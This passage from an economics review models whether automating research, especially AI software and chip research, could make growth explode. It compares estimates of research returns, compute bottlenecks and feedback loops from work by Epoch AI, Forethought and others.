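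Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022) show that better prediction can also raise or lower the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), they find that better prediction makes success more likely and searches shorter, but that much of the gain may depend on investment in testing capacity.

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, provides a real test. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, determining one protein's structure used to take months or years of laboratory work. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure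 rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on other proteins. Some of that increase may be work diverted from other proteins. Hill and Stein find no sign so far that early drug development has shifted to the newly covered proteins.

### When filtering removes too much

Better filters can also discard useful ideas. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which engineers later used to make highways safer. An AI tool built for one industry might have filtered out this idea as irrelevant to the other.

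In Mi and colleagues' model, AI condenses existing knowledge, and people use the result to think of new ideas. Researchers are less productive when they have too little material to build on or so much that it overwhelms them. When little material reaches them, faster AI progress raises their productivity because they have more to build on in the long run. Faster progress also helps when there is far too much material. Between these extremes, it leaves researchers with less material than they could use, and each of them produces less. Mi and colleagues call this an "AI trap".

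The economy still grows faster in the trap, because more people go into research. In the simplest version, long-run growth equals the rate at which AI improves. If that rate rises from 2 to 3 percent a year while each researcher becomes 10 percent less productive, the share of people in research has to rise by two thirds.

Growth in this model never accelerates, because AI improves at a constant rate by assumption. The results also require growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, so with a discount rate of 4 percent they do not apply to growth of 5 percent. More importantly, only people can have new ideas in the model, so it may describe a laboratory where AI summarises papers for scientists, but not one where AI does the research.

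### Experiments, data and practice

Machines that think faster may still have to wait for information from the world. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the number of laboratories is fixed, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research input only tenfold. The exponent on thinking is then half of λ, which also halves r. If σ is below 1, the exponent falls towards zero as thinking becomes more plentiful. But people can build more laboratories as the economy grows, and if experiments increase as fast as thinking does, λ recovers its full value. (In research on AI itself, experiments mainly need computing power.)

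Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If designing a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, instant design shortens the process only from ten years to eight. Companies could still test many more drugs at once, so the number of new drugs per year could rise by much more than the time saved would suggest. The delay matters most when each discovery depends on the results of the last one.

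*AI in Science* divides research into posing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and warns that a bottleneck in any stage can hold back the whole process. But its equation multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so a hundredfold improvement in design produces a hundred times as many discoveries even if testing does not improve.

Data also have diminishing returns, since halving the random error in an average takes four times as many observations. If technology improves in proportion to accuracy, and new data are the research input, then λ is 1, β is 2 and r is one half. Better algorithms can extract more from existing data, but each data set contains a limited amount of information. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to help more in fields with plenty of data, such as biology, than in areas of physics where informative anomalies are rare.

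Learning by doing is the improvement that comes from making and using a product. Suppose productivity rises by 25 percent each time cumulative output doubles. Output is then the research input, λ is 1, β is about 3.1 and r is about 0.32. As long as production needs people, the feedback from output to experience is too weak to sustain growth with a constant population. But if machines did all the work of production and land received 5 percent of income, the threshold for r would be only 0.05, and learning by doing alone could make growth hyperbolic.

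### Limits of the searcher and limits of the search

The β in Agrawal and colleagues' model comes from limits on what one person can know, so it would be zero for a machine that could use all existing knowledge. In Kortum's model, β comes from the rarity of exceptional ideas, which machines cannot change.

The table applies the previous section's condition that growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. It assumes that λ is 1, population is constant, output is proportional to technology, and machines do the research while people are still needed in production. For Jones's model, it also assumes that each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year.

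| Model | β | Constant research effort | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, with limited testing | 1 | Growth fades | Exponential |
| Kortum, a = 3 | 3 | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Jones, normal quality | 2 | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Jones, exponential quality | 1 | Growth fades | Exponential |
| Jones, lognormal quality | Falls towards 0 | Growth fades slowly | Hyperbolic |
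| Agrawal and colleagues, θ falls to zero | Between 0 and 1 | Growth fades | Hyperbolic |
| Agrawal and colleagues, θ stays positive | Eventually negative | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic |

With λ at 1, the economy-wide estimates of r correspond to a β between about 1.7 and 3. This range is closest to the rows where growth fades even after machines take over research. However, β could be lower for machines than for the human researchers those estimates are based on.

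## Software research on a fixed stock of computers

Economy-wide estimates of r average over farming, medicine and every other research field. Whether AI could rapidly improve itself depends on r in AI software alone, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools that let a finished model act on its own. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in that field while the stock of computers and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI software research is the closest real case to an economy that runs on knowledge alone, because a better algorithm can be used almost immediately to develop the next one, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

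Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading company's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

### Doublings that pay for themselves

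Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do per unit of computing power. If a company devotes computing power C to running them, then

research labour = C A

In the simplest model AI does all the research, so C A replaces R in the ideas production function:

growth rate of A = δ (C A)^λ A^(−β) = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since C is constant, growth accelerates when λ > β (equivalently, r > 1). The same threshold applies to an economy where machines do the research and output is proportional to A L, but here the feedback loop is shorter because better AI software increases research labour without any investment in machines.

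*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers instead of one. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next two take 6 and 18 papers and last 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers and last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite eight months after the start. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

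If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Suppose the first takes a month. With r = 3, the singularity comes after 2.7 months, and with r = 1.4, after about five and a half months. Software progress could have a large level effect even if it slows. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly as fast as recent AI progress from software and hardware combined.

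### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson use estimates from the research group Epoch AI for several kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds estimates for language models and other AI fields. The table gives Ho and Whitfill's figures as listed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

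| Software | Reported by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Image recognition | Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | – |
| Chess programs | Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming | Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | – |

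All but one of the central estimates exceed 1, which is well above the economy-wide estimates of one third and three fifths. But the data behind the software estimates are poor. To measure research on language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. Modern language models depend on residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

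Their second method uses OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while the efficiency of training language models grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year. With a weight of two thirds on computing, research input grew at about 1.15, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This estimate leaves out outside research that OpenAI could use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so counting it would raise r.

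Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high if improvements made after a model's initial training are counted, and perhaps twice as high again because newer systems can do things that older ones could not. This leads them to a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computers. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent, assuming that AI can do all AI research, that hardware stays fixed and that society does not intervene. These adjustments to r are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

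### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates progress in capability, which lets AI do more research tasks, from progress in efficiency, which lets it do more work per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do.

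Let f be the share of research tasks that AI can do, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 between tasks. As technology A improves, efficiency rises and the share of tasks left to people falls:

efficiency is proportional to A^η

1 − f = A^(−μ)

The human tasks limit total research. Even with unlimited computing power, L human researchers can achieve no more than

L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, halving the share of tasks left to people raises this ceiling about sixfold. Progress accelerates without limit only if

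λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If only the first condition holds, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but research is held up by the tasks that people still do. If only the second holds, AI takes over more and more tasks, but each gets less computing power because the stock of computers is fixed. Faster progress in either efficiency or capability cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Dividing each inequality by its right-hand side gives two measures of returns, λη/β for efficiency and λμ/((1 − σ)β) for capability, and both must exceed 1.

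For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of staff numbers at AI companies, 0.86 a year. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In his data, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

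| | Returns | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations when Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37 percent of simulations, efficiency alone prevents the explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

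Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They estimate that training became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that a factor of 2,700 came from innovations that help more at larger scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to a growth rate of only 0.09 a year, which would put returns to efficiency at about 0.1. A company that already has enormous computers might still find innovations that work at that scale. But the finding makes it doubtful that past software progress would have continued if computing power had stopped growing.

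Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and it excludes the case where AI does all the research. It treats an AI with better judgement than any person about which research to pursue as only a gain in efficiency. These omissions could bias the result in either direction.

### Whether experiments need more computers

A fixed supply of computing power for experiments could hold back AI research, as a fixed number of laboratories could in other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if the elasticity of substitution σ between thinking and experiments is 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold.

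Ho and Whitfill consider the milder case of σ = 1. Because computing has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, they divide r by three. This lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates are also below 1.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. As Eth and Davidson put it, if a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. If experiments never have to get bigger, the number a company can run and the amount of thinking it can do both grow in proportion to A. The threshold is then r > 1 again, whatever σ is.

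However, experiments also became cheaper in the past, so research input grew faster than Ho and Whitfill counted. Adding that growth to the OpenAI figures reduces r from 0.96 to 0.58. This is closer to the threshold for an explosion than the 0.32 from dividing by three, but still below it.

The reply fails if useful experiments have to be almost as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs grow as software improves. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that once the leading systems are the size of a hypothetical GPT-12, experiments on a GPT-3-sized model may reveal little about them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour and computing power substitute for each other. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from easy substitution to none. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments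 need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they do not know whether experiments need to.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that abundant AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts. Nobody knows how much this would help, since companies have never had far more research labour than their computers could support. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and measuring how much each discovers.

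### How long each round takes

An improved AI system also must be trained before it can do research, and training can take three months or more. If every round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, there can be no singularity, as the first section explained. Ord calculates how quickly the rounds would have to get shorter for a singularity to be possible.

He begins with continuous growth. If dA/dt = F(A), the time A needs to climb from A₀ to infinity is

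∫ dA / F(A), from A₀ to ∞

A singularity occurs if this integral is finite, as it is for A^p with p above 1. For F(A) = A log A, the first section's example of double-exponential growth, let x = log A. Then

dx/dt = (1/A) dA/dt = x

so x grows exponentially, and the integral becomes ∫ dx/x, which is infinite.

For example, suppose A starts at 2 and log A doubles every year, which only adds a constant to the equation. After one year A is 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and after five years it is over 4 billion. The first four doublings of A take 12, 7, 5 and 4 months. These times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., whose sum is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

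This equation could apply if each AI researcher became more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, for instance by learning from one another. But changing F(A) slightly, to A (log A)², brings back the singularity, with A becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord accepts that A log A would be a curiosity if improvement were really continuous, since researchers duplicating one another's work could easily produce a different kind of growth.

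Double-exponential growth becomes much more likely once improvement comes in rounds. Ord proves that there is a singularity, with A reaching infinity at a finite date, only if the rounds take a finite total time and A grows without bound. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/n to A.

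Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. But using gains for speed leaves less for making the systems more capable, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually. Li and colleagues model a fixed delay before each improvement becomes useful. With r at about 1.4 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by 1.4 every three months, so growth is double-exponential and keeps accelerating despite the delay.

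### Research that has to happen in order

In the ideas production function, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) objects that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

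AI research has similar limits. Many steps in training and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and adding computers doesn't shorten that sequence unless they are also faster. A million AI researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to combine what they find. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. At any moment, effective research input depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

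If that technology improves at least as fast as research input, r > 1 still leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, with no lasting acceleration. In Trammell's model, r > 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

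AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. This would raise the limit once but not remove it. Copies would also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. The argument covers only increases in the number of researchers, so AI systems that become more intelligent could still speed up progress.

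No one has measured how quickly this limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. Experimenters could measure the team size at which extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

### How fast it might go

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The timing depends on λ and β separately, not only on their ratio. Li and colleagues take central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from the same work, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and get a singularity after 16.65 months. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate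 of progress. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, the singularity would come after almost four years.

Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1 percent, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months nine times out of ten. If each one doubles efficiency, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months, because the wait for a few large discoveries is much less predictable. They offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

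Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden forecast the effect of automating AI research in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that automation initially makes progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, and that efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16 before it reaches its limits. They find a 60 percent chance of at least three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, and a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. Because they attribute only half of recent progress to software, software would have to improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years' progress in one. A large enough initial speed-up could achieve that even if progress then slowed. These probabilities depend heavily on the assumed ranges, as does their 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at all.

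AI already does part of the research, so an acceleration could begin before full automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9 percent since companies launched AI agents that write code, though they think it has been increasing.

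### What faster software would do for output

In these models A measures how much AI research a computer can do, so GDP might not accelerate even if A explodes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require. Narrow capabilities could improve faster because an AI agent can test a change to a program quickly, whereas in fields such as biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues add that supply chains and regulation can delay new technologies.

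Even broad AI capabilities might have only a level effect on output. If AI did all mental work while physical work stayed the same, physical work could limit output, as in the first section's example, where σ was one half and a hundredfold increase in one input slightly less than doubled output. For output to keep accelerating, AI would also have to make physical work more productive, or people would have to use the extra output to build more computers and robots.

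A software fizzle could also have a large effect on output. If r is 0.7 and efficiency rises thirtyfold in a year, the same computers can do thirty times as much work, including any work outside AI research that the systems can do. Output could grow very fast while businesses put that extra labour to use, even though software progress was already slowing.

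## Feedback between software, chips and the whole economy

If AI made the economy more productive, companies would spend some of the extra output on more chips, and AI systems could help design better ones. Either would let the world run more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these feedback loops in one model and calculate how much work AI would have to do for growth to become hyperbolic. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, that share would have to be only about 13 percent. That figure depends mainly on how productive chip research has been and on how easily AI's tasks can substitute for the tasks people still do.

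### Technologies that improve each other

Davidson and colleagues call a group of research fields that help one another an innovation network. The simplest has two members. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the efficiency of chips, meaning how much computing a dollar buys:

growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−β_S) H^a

growth rate of H is proportional to H^(−β_H) S^b

The exponent a measures how much better chips help software research, and b measures how much better software helps chip research. With both β's positive, either technology would slow down without the other's help. Both can grow at constant rates only if the help each receives exactly cancels its own diminishing returns:

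β_S × growth rate of S = a × growth rate of H

β_H × growth rate of H = b × growth rate of S

Multiplying the two equations gives ab = β_S β_H, and growth accelerates if ab is larger than that. If both β's are 1, a is 2 and b is 0.8, then ab is 1.6 and growth is hyperbolic, even though software helps chips only weakly. If b falls to 0.4, ab is 0.8 and growth fades.

A technology may also help its own development, and a network may have many members. The general rule then uses a matrix that lists how many further doublings of each technology follow from one doubling of each. For example:

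| | From one doubling of software | From one doubling of chip efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Further doublings of software | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Further doublings of chip efficiency | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Each doubling of software or chip efficiency leads to only half a further doubling of the same technology, so progress in either one alone would die out. But each also improves the other. Two doublings of software and three of chip efficiency lead to 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 further doublings of software and 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.3 of chip efficiency. Both numbers have grown by a factor of 1.1, and they grow by the same factor in each later round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Any initial mix of improvements settles into fixed proportions, after which each round is larger than the last by this factor. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, which extends the condition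 mr > 1 to several technologies.

### Four ways for AI to increase AI

The full model has three kinds of research (software, chips and everything else) and one sector that produces goods and services. AI does a share of the tasks in each: f_S in software research, f_H in chip research, f_A in other research and f_Y in production. The amount of AI labour depends on how many dollars' worth of chips people have bought, how much computing each dollar buys, and how efficiently the software uses that computing. If people spend a constant share of output on chips, AI labour eventually doubles when any one of output, chip efficiency or software efficiency doubles.

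Tracing the effects of one doubling of AI labour gives the condition for an explosion. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so software research input rises by f_S doublings, which raises software efficiency by r_S f_S doublings. Chip efficiency likewise rises by r_H f_H doublings.

In production, the input of labour tasks rises by f_Y doublings. If labour's share of income is 0.6, output initially rises by only 0.6 f_Y doublings, but people invest part of the gain in buildings and equipment until output has risen by the full f_Y. AI also improves general technology by r_A f_A doublings. The same investment magnifies their effect on output, so dividing by labour's share gives r_A f_A / 0.6. Every loop works through the same pool of AI labour, so the largest eigenvalue is simply the sum of these four effects. Growth is explosive, here meaning hyperbolic, if

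r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A / 0.6 + f_Y > 1

Without the software and chip terms, this is the condition Aghion and colleagues' model gives for an economy where machines do part of the research and part of the production. The two new terms matter because chips have improved much faster than the rest of the economy, relative to the research devoted to each.

Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for other research. The values for chips and other research come from Bloom and colleagues' comparison of progress with research effort. If r is 5, for example, chip efficiency grows by 35 percent a year when research effort grows by 7 percent. With these values, the four shares have weights of 1, 5, 0.53 and 1, which add up to 7.53.

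| Where AI does some of the tasks | Calculation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, in equal proportion | 1/7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 1/6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 1/5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1/1 | 100% |

Automating software research alone brings the economy only to the threshold of explosive growth, but a little automation elsewhere is then enough to cross it. Most of that help would come from chips, since a percentage point of automation in chip research counts five times as much as one in production. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts this ratio at about ten, but that figure fits a comparison of chip research with other research (5/0.53).

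Long-run growth rises slowly at first and then very steeply as automation approaches the threshold. The column estimates that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth. Automating another five percentage points would take the economy from steady growth at that doubled rate to explosive growth. The effect of the first few points of automation is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the next few.

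### How much rests on chips

Uncertainty about the return to general research (r_A) hardly matters here, though it mattered a great deal when machines replaced researchers across the economy. Raising r_A from 0.32 to 0.6, the estimate that corrects for researchers' falling ability, lowers the uniform threshold only from 13.3 to 12.5 percent. The return to chip research (r_H) has a much larger effect. The threshold would be 18 percent if r_H were 3 and 28 percent if it were 1.

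*GATE* (2025), which presents a model of the same name, uses a second estimate of r_H: Tom Davidson's earlier figure of 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. But both estimates describe decades in which engineers kept shrinking the same kind of component. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) notes that experts think the current type of chip is approaching fundamental limits.

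Another problem is that chip research requires both human thought and physical inputs such as laboratories and equipment. Forethought assumes that thought accounts for 60 percent of the inputs, which reduces r from 5 to 3. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips allow companies to train more capable AI systems as well as run more of them. Finally, it reduces the figure to 4, since the easiest improvements come first. These adjustments are rough judgements, and only the original 5 comes directly from data. All four values are well above 1, so the case for strong returns to chip research is better than the case for software, where the estimates lie on both sides of 1.

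### From a threshold to a date

An explosion can be decades away even after the threshold is crossed. In the equation dA/dt = k A^p, with p at 1.05 and technology initially growing by 30 percent a year, the singularity is 67 years away. Davidson and colleagues therefore simulate several cases, with starting values chosen to match recent trends in AI.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
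|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | 9 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | 6 |

Growth explodes soonest in the last case, even though its sum is not the highest, because software is already improving quickly and better algorithms do not require factories to produce new chips first. The sum therefore shows whether growth explodes but not how soon.

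The six-year result also depends on r_S. With AI doing 5 percent of other tasks, the other three terms add up to 0.33, so an explosion requires r_S to exceed 0.67. Davidson and colleagues' value of 1 meets that condition, but some estimates for language models do not. If r_S were 0.58, the figure that OpenAI's inputs give after counting cheaper experiments, the economy would fall just short of an explosion unless AI did about 6.5 percent of other tasks. Even then, the singularity would take much longer than six years to arrive, because the economy would be so close to the threshold.

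### What would slow the simulated economy down

The low thresholds depend most of all on setting σ between tasks at 1. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the tasks in a field, and AI labour increases a thousandfold. With σ at 1, the field's total input becomes four times as large, and another thousandfold increase makes it sixteen times as large. If σ were one half and people kept doing the same work, no amount of AI labour could raise total input by more than 25 percent. The loops would then weaken as AI labour grew, and a fixed 13 percent of tasks could not sustain an explosion. Davidson and colleagues show in an extension of their model that growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

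The main simulations hold the automation shares fixed, which is unrealistic, and letting them rise would bring the singularity closer. AI systems that became millions of times more abundant would probably also learn to do more kinds of work. It is also hard to imagine AI doing all software research but only 5 percent of other tasks for six years, unless laws or slow adoption kept it out of other jobs.

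The simulations also involve implausible rates of investment. A constant share of output goes to chips, so chip purchases explode along with output. In the last months before the singularity, the world would have to multiply its stock of computers within weeks and then within days, even though a chip factory takes years to build.

Similar doubts apply to the research itself. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of having them work in parallel. If so, an r measured in the past is weak evidence of what happens when the number of researchers grows a hundred times as fast. This problem seems especially serious for chip research, because engineers have to make and test physical prototypes in sequence.

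### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the process into three loops according to how long each takes: better software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Training a new AI system takes about three months. Bringing a new chip design into existing factories and producing a useful number of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Forethought also expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip engineers work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge in person. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly.

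Forethought estimates the chance that each loop would be strong enough to accelerate by itself once AI did all the work. The combined column gives the estimate for each loop together with those above it.

| Loop | Chance of acceleration alone | Combined with the loops above | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
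| Chip production | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought combines loops by adding up their values of r and checking whether the total exceeds 1. This is the same rule as Davidson and colleagues' sum when every automation share is 100 percent. The agreement is not independent support, because Davidson works at Forethought and Forethought's argument draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of his three co-authors on that paper.

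Production has the highest odds because robots that build more robots can multiply exponentially without any better technology. This puts the loop exactly at the threshold, so any improvement in robot technology pushes it above. Davidson and colleagues' condition gives the same result, since f_Y reaches 1 when AI does all the work of production. The main risk to this loop is that scarce materials become more expensive to extract, though Forethought replies that innovation has more than offset such scarcity in the past.

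The software and chip loops share some weaknesses. If additional computing power added little intelligence, for example, both chip loops would be weaker, and if more intelligence added little to research, all three loops would be. This overlap helps explain why Forethought's combined odds for software and chips are only 75 percent, even though the rule adds the loops together. If the software and chip estimates were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough alone would be over 80 percent. The combined odds also exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so Forethought's overall probability of acceleration is lower.

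The delays make several histories possible. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold, and then its growth slows. The chip loops drive progress later, at a slower pace. In another scenario, the feedback loops in software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so it stays close to its early-2020s pace until robots start building chip factories. Progress then accelerates for a long time because production has so much room to expand. Progress could therefore accelerate later even if software research fails to produce a lasting acceleration.

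All the loops must eventually slow as they approach physical limits, but no one knows where the limits for software are. Forethought's trillionfold estimate assumes that software could become about ten million times as efficient at learning as the human brain. *GATE*'s range for the maximum software gain is 50-fold to 100-millionfold. At the low end, a software explosion would end after fewer than six doublings. Forethought's and *GATE*'s estimates for chips are much closer, and *GATE*'s default limit is a 100,000-fold improvement.

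### When investors can see it coming

Davidson and colleagues assume that people invest a constant share of output. If investors expected AI to take over most work, they would probably spend far more in advance. The research group Epoch AI built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to include this response. In the model, a planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to make people as well off as possible over time.

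In GATE, the effective computing behind the largest AI system, a measure that also counts better software, determines how many tasks AI can do. Between a starting level and the level needed for full automation, each tenfold increase in effective computing automates the same number of additional tasks. If the second level is 10,000 times the first, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks people still did at the start.

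Hardware and software each follow the ideas production function, with money as the research input. Measuring research in money makes the returns look lower. *GATE* assumes that doubling spending on chip research buys only 27 percent more research labour, so chip efficiency doubles about 1.8 times when cumulative spending doubles, instead of the 5.2 times it would if labour rose in proportion to spending. If companies could run more AI researchers without driving up the cost of each, 5.2 would be the better estimate.

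GATE also includes several obstacles to growth that the other model leaves out. Chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, and the rate of progress in a technology falls in proportion to the number of doublings left before its limit. Expanding quickly also costs more. With the default settings, increasing ordinary capital by 10 percent in a year costs 5 percent extra, and doubling it costs 50 percent extra. The extra cost rises even faster for chips. Better chip designs improve only new chips, while better software improves the whole stock. The economist Ben Golub praised this distinction in a review for Epoch AI.

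Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, even with these constraints, simulated growth exceeds 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. It passes 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

This growth has a different cause from the explosion in Davidson and colleagues' model. In GATE, AI does no research and general technology stays constant, so growth comes from accumulating chips that do the work of people. Tasks are also harder to substitute for one another, with σ at about 0.61. At that value, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise the economy's total labour input at most 2.5-fold, however many chips people build, and automating 70 percent can raise it at most 21-fold. Growth stays high because AI keeps taking over new tasks, which raises this limit. After full automation,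 models of this kind usually settle at a high but constant growth rate.

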